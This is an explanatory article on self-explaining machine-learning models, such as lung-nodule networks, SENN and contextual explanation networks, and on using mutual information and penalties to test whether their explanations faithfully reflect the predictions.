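# Self-Explaining Models and the Use of Mutual Information to Test Whether Their Explanations Are Faithful

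## What a self-explaining model is and what faithfulness requires

A self-explaining model is a machine-learning model that gives both a prediction and an explanation of that prediction for each input. The explanation may be a set of weights, a selection of words from a text, scores on properties that people recognise, or a sentence. Developers build such models mostly for fields like medicine and criminal justice, where people who must act on a prediction want to know what it is based on. Definitions vary. *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs* (2026) reserves the term for models that tie predictions to human-understandable concepts or to prototypes (typical examples), while Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), writing about software systems in general in *In Terms of Explainability*, find no universally applicable definition yet.

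A neural network can read a computed tomography (CT) scan of a lung nodule, a small growth that may or may not be cancer, and output a malignancy score along with scores for visual attributes that radiologists look at. One of these attributes is spiculation, the spikes that radiate from a nodule's edge. Spiculation raises the suspicion of cancer because benign nodules usually have smooth borders and malignant ones often have irregular borders, according to *CIRDataset* (2022), which released a public set of annotated nodules. A radiologist who sees high scores for both malignancy and spiculation will naturally take the spiculation score as the reason for the malignancy score, but outputting the two together doesn't guarantee that it is.

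Shen, Han and colleagues (2018), in *An Interpretable Deep Hierarchical Semantic Convolutional Neural Network*, and LaLonde, Torigian and Bagci (2019), in *Encoding Visual Attributes in Capsules for Explainable Medical Diagnoses*, built networks similar to this one. Elton (2020), in *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI*, objected that neither team had presented evidence that the attribute scores were related to the diagnosis. Elton added that the networks did not report a weight for each attribute and might rely just as heavily on properties they never output. The spiculation score explains the malignancy score only if the network uses what the spiculation score measures to compute malignancy, and if changes in that property move the malignancy score in the direction a reader of the explanation expects.

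The alternative to a self-explaining model is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after training. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), fits a simple model, such as a linear regression, to the behaviour of any trained classifier near one input. Camburu points out in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that a post-hoc method doesn't change the model's predictions, whereas a self-explaining model usually trains its predictor and explanation generator together, so learning to explain affects what the predictor learns. This can lower or raise accuracy. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, adding the attribute outputs to the network raised its accuracy on malignancy from 83.4% to 84.2%.

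### Faithful and plausible explanations

A model that explains itself may not do so faithfully. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that built-in interpretability is a claim that has to pass the same tests as a post-hoc method. Their example is attention, the weights that a language network places on the words it reads. Researchers had treated those weights as a ready-made explanation until work published in 2019 cast doubt on whether they reflected the network's reasoning.

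Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. Papers often conflate the two. They imagine a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. In that setting, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

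They also construct a system whose explanations help users but are unfaithful. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions. Better decisions by users are therefore no evidence of faithfulness. Human approval of an explanation is no evidence either, because people who could already judge its accuracy would not need the explanation.

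For a related reason, agreement with human labels does not show whether an explanation is faithful. The nodule network could match the radiologists' spiculation ratings on every scan and still not use spiculation when it computes malignancy. It could also misidentify a blood vessel touching the nodule as a spike and raise both the spiculation and malignancy scores as a result. A faithful explanation would then give a high spiculation score for a nodule that has no spikes. Shen and colleagues show one nodule on which their network got four of five attributes wrong and the benign verdict right, and another on which it got every attribute right and the verdict wrong. These cases show that the network made errors, but not whether it used the attributes to reach its verdicts.

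The phrase "reflecting the reasoning process" is harder to define. Elton distinguishes an explanation that reproduces a model's input-output behaviour from a mechanistic one, which gives a simplified but true account of the data transformations inside the model. The distinction matters because many models can fit the same data equally well through different internal computations, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. Elton cites work on detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans in which the visualised explanations differed between training runs that differed only in their random starting values. A simple stand-in model that reproduces every output of the nodule network may therefore compute those outputs in a different way.

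Papers also disagree about terms and formulas, as Subhash, Chen and colleagues document in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022). *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the proxies researchers use can lead to different conclusions. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend measuring how faithful an explanation is, for a given model and task or for a given region of inputs, rather than asking whether it is faithful or not. Their reason is that an explanation simplifies and so loses information, which means it is always possible to find an input on which it deviates from the model.

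### Three ways to wire an explanation in

How much there is to test depends on where the explanation sits in the computation. In the loosest arrangement, the network computes the explanation alongside the prediction. An early stack of layers, the shared trunk, turns the scan into a list of numbers, and separate branches use those numbers to predict malignancy and each attribute. Removing the spiculation branch from the finished network would leave every malignancy score unchanged. Models that write sentences can have the same weakness. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an added text generator that learns from human-written explanations to produce sentences that sound right, though nothing ties them to the decision.

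Other designs compute the explanation first and then apply it to make the prediction. In *Contextual Explanation Networks*, Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing (2017) use this approach to classify households as poor or not poor. Their network uses satellite imagery of the area to generate the weights of a small linear model, which then classifies the household from answers to a household survey. The weights are the explanation, and the model cannot make a prediction without them. Al-Shedivat and colleagues contrast this with LIME, whose explanations are never the basis for the predictions.

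Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, generalise the idea to the form f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x), where each h measures how strongly a concept is present in the input x and each θ is that concept's weight for that input. They acknowledge that if the weights can change freely from one input to the next, the formula is no more interpretable than any deep network, so they penalise weights that change too quickly as the input changes.

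An explanation can also restrict what the predictor sees. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) train one module to pick a few words from a beer review and a second module to predict the rating from those words alone. The rest of the review can affect the prediction only through which words are picked, and this restriction is the case for faithfulness. For the beer's appearance, the system picked 14% of the words, and 96% of its picks lay in sentences that annotators had marked as being about appearance, which is a measure of plausibility.

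The published designs of both nodule networks are more tightly connected than Elton's description of them as branches joined near the base, which would put them in the loosest arrangement. In Shen and colleagues' network, the malignancy layer takes input from the trunk's features and from an inner layer of every attribute branch. Information can therefore reach the malignancy prediction by two routes, and the diagram cannot show how much takes each.

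The June 2020 version of LaLonde and colleagues' network computes malignancy solely from the attribute units. But each of the six attributes is a vector of 16 numbers whose magnitude represents the score, and the malignancy layer takes the full vectors as input. The radiologist therefore sees six numbers, while the network predicts malignancy from 96. A network's architecture can show that a path runs from explanation to prediction, but determining what information the path carries, and how much, requires measurement.

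### From expert systems to a proposed measurement

Programs that explain themselves are older than any of these networks. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s reasoned with hand-written rules, and many explained how they reached a conclusion by translating into English the rules they had just applied. These explanations were close to faithful without extra work, because the trace consisted of the steps the program had actually carried out. But in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout (1981) observed that a translated trace can describe what a program did but cannot justify it, because the knowledge behind the rules is needed only to write the program and never appears in the code. Swartout responded by building a system that both created expert programs and explained them, and described it at length in *XPLAIN* (1983).

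Neural networks reversed the earlier difficulty by making justifications easy to produce and traces hard to read. *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and Rohrbach, 2016) separates introspection explanations, which describe how a model arrives at its output, from justification explanations, which describe how the visible evidence is compatible with that output. The paper's model generates justifications, such as "This is a Western Grebe because it has red eyes." The designs that select words, generate weights or score attributes followed between 2016 and 2018, each tying the explanation to the output in a different way.

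In 2020, Elton proposed using mutual information, a quantity from information theory, to measure how strongly the explanation and the prediction each relate to the layer where their branches split. This check does not depend on the model's design.

### Measuring what two outputs share

Suppose the nodule network gives only yes-or-no outputs, and that it has processed 200 nodules with these invented results:

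| | Output: malignant | Output: benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output: spiculated | 82 | 18 | 100 |
| Output: not spiculated | 18 | 82 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Write X for the spiculation output and Y for the malignancy output. The entropy of Y is the average uncertainty about it:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

With 100 malignant and 100 benign outputs this comes to 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and H(X) is 1 bit as well. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and 1 bit is about 0.69 nats.) The joint entropy H(X,Y) applies the same formula to the four inner cells, whose probabilities are 0.41, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.41, and gives 1.68 bits. Mutual information is the overlap:

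I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y) = 1 + 1 − 1.68 = 0.32 bits

(Elton's paper prints this identity with the signs reversed, which would make the quantity negative.) Learning the spiculation output reduces uncertainty about the malignancy output by 0.32 bits out of 1. The mutual information would be zero if all four cells held 50 nodules, and 1 bit if the two outputs always agreed. Mutual information is above zero for any statistical dependence, whereas ordinary correlation picks up only straight-line relations.

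So the two outputs share information, but we can't tell from the table whether the network uses one to compute the other, because two quite different networks produce the same table.

In one of them, 100 of the nodules have an irregular edge and 100 a smooth edge, and the two branches detect the edge separately. Each branch is right nine times in ten, and their errors are independent. Among the irregular nodules, 81 then get both outputs (spiculated and malignant), 9 get only the first, 9 only the second and 1 neither. Among the smooth nodules, 1 gets both, 9 get only the first, 9 only the second and 81 neither. Adding the two groups gives the table above, although neither branch uses information from the other.

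In the other network, the spiculation branch works as before, but the malignancy output depends directly on the spiculation output. The two outputs agree 82 times in 100 regardless of the edge, and the totals are the same as in the first network.

Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z), can distinguish these networks. It is the mutual information between X and Y that remains once a third variable Z is known. To compute it, we calculate I(X;Y) separately for each value of Z and average the results, weighted by how common each value is. Let Z be the edge. In the network with separate branches, 90% of irregular nodules get a malignant output whether or not the spiculation output is positive (81 of 90, and 9 of 10), so I(X;Y|Z) is zero. In the network that reads the spiculation output, I(X;Y|Z) is about 0.12 bits.

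The data-processing inequality is the rule that processing cannot add information about the source. If C depends on A only through B, then I(A;C) ≤ I(A;B). A branch therefore cannot carry more information about the nodule than it receives from the trunk. In the network with separate branches, each output shares 0.53 bits with the edge, so the outputs cannot share more than 0.53 bits with each other.

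The inequality sets only an upper limit on the information two outputs share, but in practice the amount is rarely zero. Two hospitals could train two networks with no weights in common, one to predict spiculation and one to predict malignancy, and run both on the same patients. Their outputs would still share information because spiky nodules are more often cancerous. Training labels can strengthen the link. In the nodule collection that Shen and colleagues used, the malignancy labels record radiologists' suspicion rather than a pathologist's diagnosis, and the same radiologists rated the attributes. A radiologist who noticed spikes may well have rated both spiculation and malignancy higher, and a network trained to imitate both sets of ratings will learn the association.

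Conditioning on a third variable removes only the shared sources that the variable captures. If both branches also respond to the nodule's size, I(X;Y|edge) will be above zero even though neither branch uses the other's output. Conditioning on the entire scan removes too much. A trained network without randomness always gives the same outputs for the same scan, which leaves no uncertainty, so the conditional mutual information is zero however the network is wired, even when the explanation produces the prediction. Overwriting the spiculation output by hand avoids the problem, because the malignancy output would change in the network that uses the spiculation output but not in the one with separate branches.

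## Building a model that generates the weights it predicts with

Even when a model has to use the weights it generates, those weights may not mean what they would in an ordinary linear model. Two designs that set the pattern for such models address this problem. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola penalise misleading weights during training, while Al-Shedivat and colleagues separate the inputs that determine the weights from the inputs that the weights multiply.

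### From a linear model to a self-explaining neural network

A linear regression predicts f(x) = θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + … + θₙxₙ. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give three reasons people can interpret such a model: each input is a measured quantity, each weight gives the direction and size of that input's effect, and the effects add up. They then make the model more flexible in three steps while trying to keep those properties.

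They begin by letting the weights depend on the input, so that θ becomes a function θ(x), which a neural network computes. Size could then count for more in one lung nodule than in another, though each nodule would still get a linear formula. Next they replace the raw inputs with concepts, because a weight on a single pixel tells a person very little. A concept encoder, h, turns the image into k scores. Experts can design these concepts, the scores can measure distance from stored examples, or the encoder can learn them from data. The last step is an aggregator, g, which combines the weighted concepts, usually by adding them:

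f(x) = g(θ₁(x)h₁(x), …, θₖ(x)hₖ(x))

When a neural network generates θ, they call the model a self-explaining neural network, or SENN. Its explanation of a prediction is the list of k concept scores with their weights. The definition sets five conditions:

- P1: g is monotone and completely additively separable, which means that each weighted concept makes its own contribution to the output and the contributions do not interact.
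- P2: Raising any product zᵢ = θᵢhᵢ never lowers the output (∂g/∂zᵢ ≥ 0).
- P3: θ is locally difference-bounded by h. Around every input x₀ there is a neighbourhood, and a constant L, such that ‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖. The weights may change only as the concepts change, and at a limited rate.
- P4: Each hᵢ(x) is an interpretable representation of x.
- P5: k is small.

The choice of g determines whether P1 and P2 hold. P4 and P5 depend on the application, so the builder has to ensure them case by case. Only P3 needs special treatment in training.

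In an invented example, the encoder scores a nodule at 0.8 for spiculation, 0.5 for size and 0.9 for calcification (calcium deposits), and the weight generator returns weights of 2.0, 1.0 and −1.5. Multiplying each score by its weight gives contributions of 1.60, 0.50 and −1.35, which add up to 0.75. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−0.75), converts that sum to a 68% probability of malignancy. A doctor would read this as a nodule that looks suspicious mainly because of its spikes, though the calcium makes cancer less likely.

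### Why the linear form guarantees nothing

Nothing in the formula itself supports the doctor's reading. Let the three scores be the inputs, so that h(x) = x, and take any function f at all, including the output of a network that nobody can interpret. Define the weights as

θ(x) = f(x) x / ‖x‖²

where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared inputs. Multiplying these weights by the inputs and adding up gives f(x)‖x‖²/‖x‖², which is f(x). The "linear" model therefore reproduces f exactly at every input other than zero.

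For the nodule above, ‖x‖² = 0.64 + 0.25 + 0.81 = 1.70, so each weight is 0.75/1.70, or about 0.44, times the score it multiplies:

| | Score | Original weight | Contribution | Weight from the formula | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiculation | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.60 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Size | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Calcification | 0.9 | −1.5 | −1.35 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Total | | | 0.75 | | 0.75 |

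If the model's output is 2x₁ + x₂ − 1.5x₃ for every nodule, the original weights give each input's effect correctly. But the formula's weights make calcification look like the strongest evidence for cancer, when more calcification would lower the score. The formula always puts the largest weight on the largest input, and all its contributions have the same sign as the output, so no input can appear as evidence against the prediction.

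These empty weights meet all five conditions. Addition satisfies P1 and P2, and three readable scores satisfy P4 and P5. Any smooth f satisfies P3, because L can be any finite number and can differ from point to point. Any protection SENN offers against empty weights must therefore come from how it is trained.

### What the gradient penalty adds

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola train all the parts together on a loss with three terms:

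L_y(f(x), y) + λ L_θ(f) + ξ L_h(x, x̂)

The first term is the ordinary classification error. The third applies when the model has to learn its own concepts. A decoder reconstructs the input from the concept scores as x̂, and L_h measures how far x̂ is from the input. This pushes the concepts to keep the information in the input, and a sparsity constraint pushes them to overlap less. The training examples that score highest on a concept are displayed to show people what it stands for.

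The middle term deals with the weights:

L_θ(f) = ‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀJₕ(x)‖

Here ∇ₓf is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each input, and Jₕ is the Jacobian, a table of the rates at which each concept score changes with each input. If the weights were constant, the chain rule would make the two terms in the penalty equal, and the penalty would be zero. When the weights vary, the product rule adds the term h(x)ᵀJ_θ(x) to the gradient. This term is the change in the output due to changes in the weights, and the penalty is its size. Near x, a model with a low penalty behaves like the linear model it displays.

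In the nodule example, h(x) = x, so the penalty is the distance between the weights and the gradient, which is (2, 1, −1.5) everywhere. The original weights match the gradient, so their penalty is zero, while the formula's weights have a penalty of about 2.6. Training with the penalty would favour the original weights, although both sets predict equally well.

The penalty does not guarantee that the weights show how the output responds to changes in the input. Training balances the penalty against accuracy, so it may not reach zero, and training applies it only at the inputs it samples. Even where the penalty is zero, the weights are only guaranteed to describe the effect of very small changes. One example is f(x) = √(x₁² + x₂²) with weights x₁/f(x) and x₂/f(x). At the point (3, 4), the output is 5 and the weights are 0.6 and 0.8, which equal the gradient, so the penalty is zero. The second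 input's contribution is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, but setting that input to zero lowers the output by only 2, from 5 to 3, because the weights change as the input changes.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's test of faithfulness would not catch this. They remove one feature at a time, record the drop in the predicted probability, and check whether the drops correlate with the weights. In SENN, they remove a feature by setting its weight to zero and leaving the others unchanged. When the model adds up its terms, this lowers the total by exactly θᵢhᵢ, so a high correlation follows largely from arithmetic. A harder test would change the input and let the network generate new weights.

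### Accuracy and stability in the 2018 experiments

The early accuracy results were good for their time. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's network predicted the scores that COMPAS, a commercial tool, gives defendants for their risk of reoffending. Using data about the defendants, it reached 82.02% accuracy, against 78.54% for logistic regression. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the network reached 99.11% with no gradient penalty and 98.7% at the strongest setting they tried, so enforcing stability lowered accuracy by at most about 0.4 points. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it reached 78.56%. They considered that on par for networks of its size, but the standard VGG-16 network that Al-Shedivat and colleagues used as a baseline reached about 90.6%. The results show that small networks can take this form with little loss of accuracy, but it remains unclear how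 much accuracy stronger networks would lose.

The penalty made explanations more stable, as its designers intended. For each input, they searched for the nearby point that changed the explanation most, relative to the change in the concepts. SENN's explanations moved much less than those of LIME and the other post-hoc methods they compared. They could use gradients to look for SENN's worst case but had to search blindly for LIME's, with a limit of 40 tries, so the comparison if anything favoured LIME. In one COMPAS example, the network trained with the penalty gave consistent explanations for two people who differed only in whether the data recorded them as African American.

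Stability is a limited achievement, though. An explanation that is the same for every input is perfectly stable whatever the model does.

### Attacks on the learned concepts

A SENN explanation consists of weights and concept scores, but the stability condition, P3, constrains only the weights. It compares changes in the weights θ with changes in the concept scores h, so it can still hold when a tiny change to the image makes the scores jump.

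Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, exploited this gap. They trained a SENN with 12 concepts on MNIST using the original code, then searched for small changes to an image of a 9 that would bring its concept scores close to those of a 2 while keeping the predicted label at 9. They found such changes, and the weights hardly changed. Across the test set, an altered image's concept scores were typically closer to those of an image of a different digit than an unaltered image's scores were to those of its nearest neighbour of the same digit.

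Zheng and colleagues also attacked PrototypeDL, a network that classifies an image by its distance from 15 learned examples. Its weights are constants, so it scores perfectly on the stability measure. After the attack, the nearest example to one image of a 2 was a 0, although the network still labelled the image 2. They suggest training against such attacks or adding a stability condition for h itself.

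*Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited*, a project write-up, argues that rebuilding the input is the wrong goal for the concept encoder. An encoder that has to reconstruct a digit must record its slant and thickness, which don't affect the digit's identity, and it doesn't have to give each property its own score. When the project added random noise to the concept scores and decoded the results, images from a variational encoder, which training pushes towards a smooth spread of scores, degraded visibly less than SENN's, at similar accuracy. The evidence is mostly pictures, and the project found no clear improvement in how well the concepts separated.

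Gandini and Genoni were more critical of SENN after replicating it for *Evaluating Explainable AI*, a 2024–25 course paper at the University of Trento. They reached 98.9% accuracy on MNIST, close to the original figure, but judged that SENN failed to provide meaningful explanations. They found LIME and Integrated Gradients, another post-hoc method, more faithful and easier to interpret. Their analysis is modest evidence because it was mainly qualitative and covered only digits, but it does show that a replication can reproduce the accuracy without producing readable concepts. Even when a concept is readable, its score can carry information that its name doesn't convey.

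Later versions of SENN mostly restrict what the model may express or apply it to new tasks. *Q-SENN* (Norrenbrock et al., 2024) allows each feature to count only for a class, against it or not at all, and assigns about five features to each class on average. Alabdallah, Hamed and colleagues adapted SENN to survival analysis, which predicts the time until an event such as death. Their model's explanations were more stable than those of a neural additive model, which learns a separate curve for each input, but the additive model handled uninformative inputs better, and a hybrid of the two handled them best. *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025) keeps the original three-part loss and applies it to a system that learns to allocate network capacity.

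### Contextual explanation networks

Al-Shedivat and colleagues released their design in 2017, a year before SENN, and published the final version in 2020. It divides the data about each case into a context, c, and a set of readable attributes, x. An encoder, which can be as complex as necessary, turns the context into parameters θ, and a simple model with those parameters makes the prediction from the attributes. In general form,

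P(Y | x, c) = ∫ P(Y | x, θ) P(θ | c) dθ

In the experiments, the encoder is deterministic and maps each context c to a single θ = φ(c), so the prediction is P(Y | x, φ(c)), with no integral over θ.

Keeping the context c separate from the attributes x blocks the empty solution described above without a gradient penalty. That solution needs weights that depend on the attributes they multiply, but the encoder never receives the attributes. If the context stays fixed, the weights do too, so raising attribute i by one unit changes the log-odds of the prediction by exactly θᵢ.

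This protection holds only when the context and the attributes are separate. In the digit experiments, the attributes were a shrunken copy or a summary of the same image that served as context, and in one medical experiment the same 50 variables filled both roles. Even with separate data, the encoder can predict the answer from the context alone, so that the attributes contribute nothing. The designers use an entropy penalty to counter this. They also acknowledge that the step from context to weights remains a black box, however the weights are generated.

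An unrestricted encoder could also produce a different, overfitted linear model for every case. To prevent this, the network learns a shared dictionary of K sparse weight vectors, and the encoder only decides how to mix them:

φ(c) = α₁(c)θ₁ + … + α_K(c)θ_K, where every αₖ(c) ≥ 0 and they sum to 1

If two dictionary entries give brick walls weights of 1.2 and 0.2, and the encoder mixes them 75 to 25 for a household, the weight for that household is 0.95. People can inspect the dictionary to see which patterns of explanation the model uses overall. With a single entry, the network reduces to an ordinary linear model.

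In the poverty experiment, the attributes were 65 survey variables about household clusters in Uganda. The context was satellite images, summarised by a frozen image network that earlier researchers had trained to predict night-time light. The dictionary had 16 entries, but the encoder ended up using only two. It mostly selected one for urban areas and the other for rural areas, and the two gave quite different weights to variables such as the reliability of the water source.

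| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on images | 62.5% | 68.1 |
| Logistic regression on survey answers | 75.7% | 82.2 |
| Plain neural network on both | 77.4% | 78.7 |
| Mixture of experts | 77.9% | 85.4 |
| Contextual explanation network | 81.5% | 84.2 |

AUC is the chance, here in percent, that a model ranks a randomly chosen poor cluster above a randomly chosen one that isn't poor. The test set had only 142 clusters, so the 4.1-point lead in accuracy over the plain network is a difference of about six clusters. The standard error on each accuracy figure is over three points, so the lead is suggestive at best. The mixture of experts came out ahead on AUC. It uses the same kind of dictionary but averages the entries' predictions instead of their weights, so its prediction doesn't come from a single linear formula that a person could read.

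Larger datasets give firmer evidence that the design reduces accuracy very little, if at all. On 25,000 film reviews, the contextual network's error was 5.92%, about the same as the 5.94% of an earlier method that had also trained on 50,000 unlabelled reviews. Its errors on MNIST (0.73% to 0.76%) and CIFAR-10 (9.2% to 9.6%) were slightly above or below those of ordinary image networks (0.75% and 9.4%). The contextual network also needed fewer training examples to get near its best accuracy, which Al-Shedivat and colleagues attribute to the constraint of predicting through a simple model.

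The simple model can have several outputs. For survival prediction, it was a conditional random field, which predicts linked outputs together. It divides the future into intervals and gives each a yes-or-no output for whether the patient has died, ruling out any sequence in which a patient returns to life. The encoder generates separate weights for each interval, so a doctor could see how much cancer or a coma affects the predicted risk in the first week and a year later.

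On records of 9,105 seriously ill patients, the weight-generating model had a relative error of 0.56 in the predicted time of death, compared with 0.62 when the same kind of neural network fed features without readable meanings into the random field. At the earliest of three checkpoints, however, the less readable model predicted survival more accurately (87.7% compared with 85.5%). By plotting the weights over time, the researchers also found that the data mistakenly included a variable recording whether the patient had died in hospital. They removed it because it revealed the outcome the model was supposed to predict.

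### Comparison with LIME

When LIME is applied to a contextual explanation network with linear explanations, its local fit should recover the linear model already inside the classifier. Al-Shedivat and colleagues prove that it approximately does so for two-class problems under three conditions. The encoder must be deterministic and Lipschitz, meaning that it gives similar weights to similar contexts. LIME must draw its samples from a distribution concentrated around the case being explained, and it must fit them by minimising squared error in the log-odds.

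The proof treats LIME as a least-squares regression. Every sampled context lies near the original one, so the encoder gives each sample nearly the same weights. LIME is therefore fitting points that nearly share one linear formula, and the weights it finds are close to those in the formula. The proof bounds the probability that LIME's weights differ from the network's by more than a distance t, and the bound shrinks as t grows. Large differences are therefore unlikely, but an exact match isn't guaranteed.

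The proof also assumes that the context and the attributes are sampled independently. When they are the same data, changing the attributes also changes the weights, and LIME measures the combined effect. The theorem therefore supports the generated weights only when the context and the attributes are separate inputs.

Other classifiers offer no such guarantee, and Al-Shedivat and colleagues showed what can happen without it in an experiment on MNIST and the film reviews. Each example had a clean version, which served as context, and a version with random noise added, which served as the readable attributes. They trained an ordinary network to classify the clean versions, then used LIME to explain its predictions in terms of the noisy ones. A contextual network instead generated weights from the clean version and applied them to the noisy one.

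As the noise grew, LIME kept fitting the ordinary network's decisions almost perfectly, even when the features it used were essentially pure noise, while the contextual network's accuracy fell. Randomly discarding attributes instead of adding noise produced the same contrast.

The fall in accuracy warns anyone building a system that the attributes can't support an explanation, whereas LIME's close fit gave no warning. But this contrast depends on the contextual network using its attributes. The clean context contained everything needed to classify the examples, so the network could in principle have ignored the noise and stayed accurate, with weights as meaningless as LIME's. That didn't happen in these runs, but high accuracy alone doesn't prove that the attributes matter.

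### Later models and a return of the empty solution

*Contextualized Policy Recovery* (2023) places contextual explanation networks in a family that goes back to the varying-coefficient models of 1993, whose regression weights change smoothly with another variable. The review *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) describes the current form of these models as a single deep encoder that takes a case's context as input and outputs the parameters of the model for that case. It lists uses in personalised disease modelling and drug development.

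Another approach uses neither a separate context nor a gradient penalty. In *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data*, Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka (2023) train a network to read a row of a table and generate a linear model for that row. The loss is the prediction error plus an L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the weights and so encourages the network to use few of them. Across 35 datasets, its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of an equivalent black-box network or of CatBoost, a leading method based on decision trees. *ECG-IMN* (2026) applies the same idea to electrocardiograms, generating weights for the signals from all 12 leads.

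Kadra and colleagues describe the explanations as a free lunch. In their view, the network learns by itself to give neighbouring rows similar linear models. They tested this on a toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes. The linear model for one point correctly classified 84% of its ten nearest neighbours and 77% of its nearest 200. Because they drew neighbours from both classes, guessing would get about half right. The linear models were useful beyond their own point, but classifying neighbours correctly is a much looser requirement than having correct weights.

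*Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a network can be fully accurate even when its weights are meaningless. Suppose the target is x₁ + 3x₂. At the point (2, 4) the correct value is 14, and the network can produce it with weights of 7 and 0 just as well as with 1 and 3. This problem is similar to the empty solution for SENN. LIME, sampling close to that point, would return 1 and 3, because that is how the output responds to changes in the inputs.

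The L1 penalty can make this problem worse. Weights of 0 and 3.5 also give 14, and the penalty on them is smaller because their total size is 3.5, compared with 4 for the true weights. Hammer and colleagues found the same effect in a trained network. They generated data from 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ plus a little noise and examined one test point, where the true effects of the two inputs were 0.67 and 0.90. The network's weights were −0.005 and 0.009, and almost all of the prediction came from the constant term. A reader would have concluded that neither input mattered. Both inputs were close to zero at that point, so the network could predict accurately with the smallest penalty by relying on the constant. A more complex network did better on the same point, with weights of 0.49 and 0.70.

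They considered a gradient penalty like SENN's as the remedy and saw two drawbacks. The gradient of a deep network can pick up tiny fluctuations that say little about the broader trend, and penalising it requires derivatives of derivatives, which take a lot of memory. Their replacement checks the weights over a wider area. It creates artificial points between a row and its neighbours, then compares the full network's prediction at each of these points with the prediction from the row's own linear formula:

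L = (1/K) Σ (f(x̃ₖ) − w₀(x) − Σⱼ wⱼ(x)x̃ₖⱼ)²

Here x̃ₖ is the k-th artificial point and w(x) are the weights for the original row. With this term, the simpler network's weights at the test point became 0.66 and 0.91, and its overall prediction error barely changed.

On a benchmark with a step-like target, the new penalty reduced the error in the local effects from 3.95 to 0.13, while LIME's error on a comparable black-box network was 3.20. A large gain was to be expected, because the penalty trains the network to minimise something close to this error. The methods mostly performed about equally on measures of whether the explanation ranks the inputs in the right order, though on the step-like data the penalty raised one such score from 0.34 to 0.81, level with LIME's.

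Across seven real datasets, the mean AUC rose from 0.808 without the new penalty to 0.818 with it. Ordinary logistic regression, which uses the same weights for every row, averaged 0.820.

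## Testing whether the generated weights do any work

A contextual explanation network always multiplies its weights by the attributes, but the choice of weights can determine the prediction regardless of the attributes. Al-Shedivat and colleagues explain that this can happen when the context reveals the label and the encoder is powerful enough to extract it. The network can then learn one fixed weight vector for each class, and the encoder outputs the vector for the class it infers from the context.

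The weights can still look sensible when this happens. In an invented poverty model with two yes-or-no survey answers, two of the vectors give electricity a weight of −0.8 and brick walls a weight of −0.5, but one has a constant term of 4 and the other −4. Under the first vector, the probability that a household is poor is between 94% and 98% whatever the answers are. Under the second, it never exceeds 2%. A reader would correctly see that electricity lowers the predicted probability of poverty, but under either vector no combination of answers can change the verdict.

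### The two-class case in bits

The conditional entropy H(Y|θ) is the average uncertainty about the label Y that remains once the weight vector θ is known. The vector therefore supplies I(Y;θ) = H(Y) − H(Y|θ), and the attributes X can add to it:

I(Y;X,θ) = I(Y;θ) + I(Y;X|θ), where I(Y;X|θ) ≤ H(Y|θ)

With two equally common classes, H(Y) is 1 bit. One vector per class gives I(Y;θ) = 1 and H(Y|θ) = 0, so I(Y;X|θ) must be zero. Between this extreme and a vector that reveals nothing, the numbers are as follows, if guesses from the two vectors are equally reliable:

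| Labels guessed correctly from the vector alone | I(Y;θ), bits | H(Y\|θ), the most the attributes can add |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 70% | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 |

The last column gives only an upper bound on how much the attributes contribute, so a high H(Y|θ) doesn't show that they contribute anything. Al-Shedivat and colleagues therefore read it together with accuracy. If the network is accurate and H(Y|θ) is high, the attributes must be supplying the information about Y that θ lacks. High accuracy with low entropy points to spurious explanations. Low accuracy with high entropy suggests that the attributes are poor predictors, at least within a linear model, and that the builder should choose others.

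### A penalty on revealing vectors

To remedy this, they reward a high H(Y|θ) during training by minimising the prediction loss minus λH(Y|θ), where λ sets the strength of the reward.

In their example, each point has two attributes and a context, and the context alone separates the two classes perfectly. Without the penalty, a network with a two-vector dictionary learns two dividing lines and applies each one only to points of a single class. With the penalty, it learns lines that separate the classes by their attributes. Both solutions are accurate. Builders have to add the penalty themselves, because the general training objective that *Context-Adaptive Inference* gives for this family of models rewards only the fit to the data.

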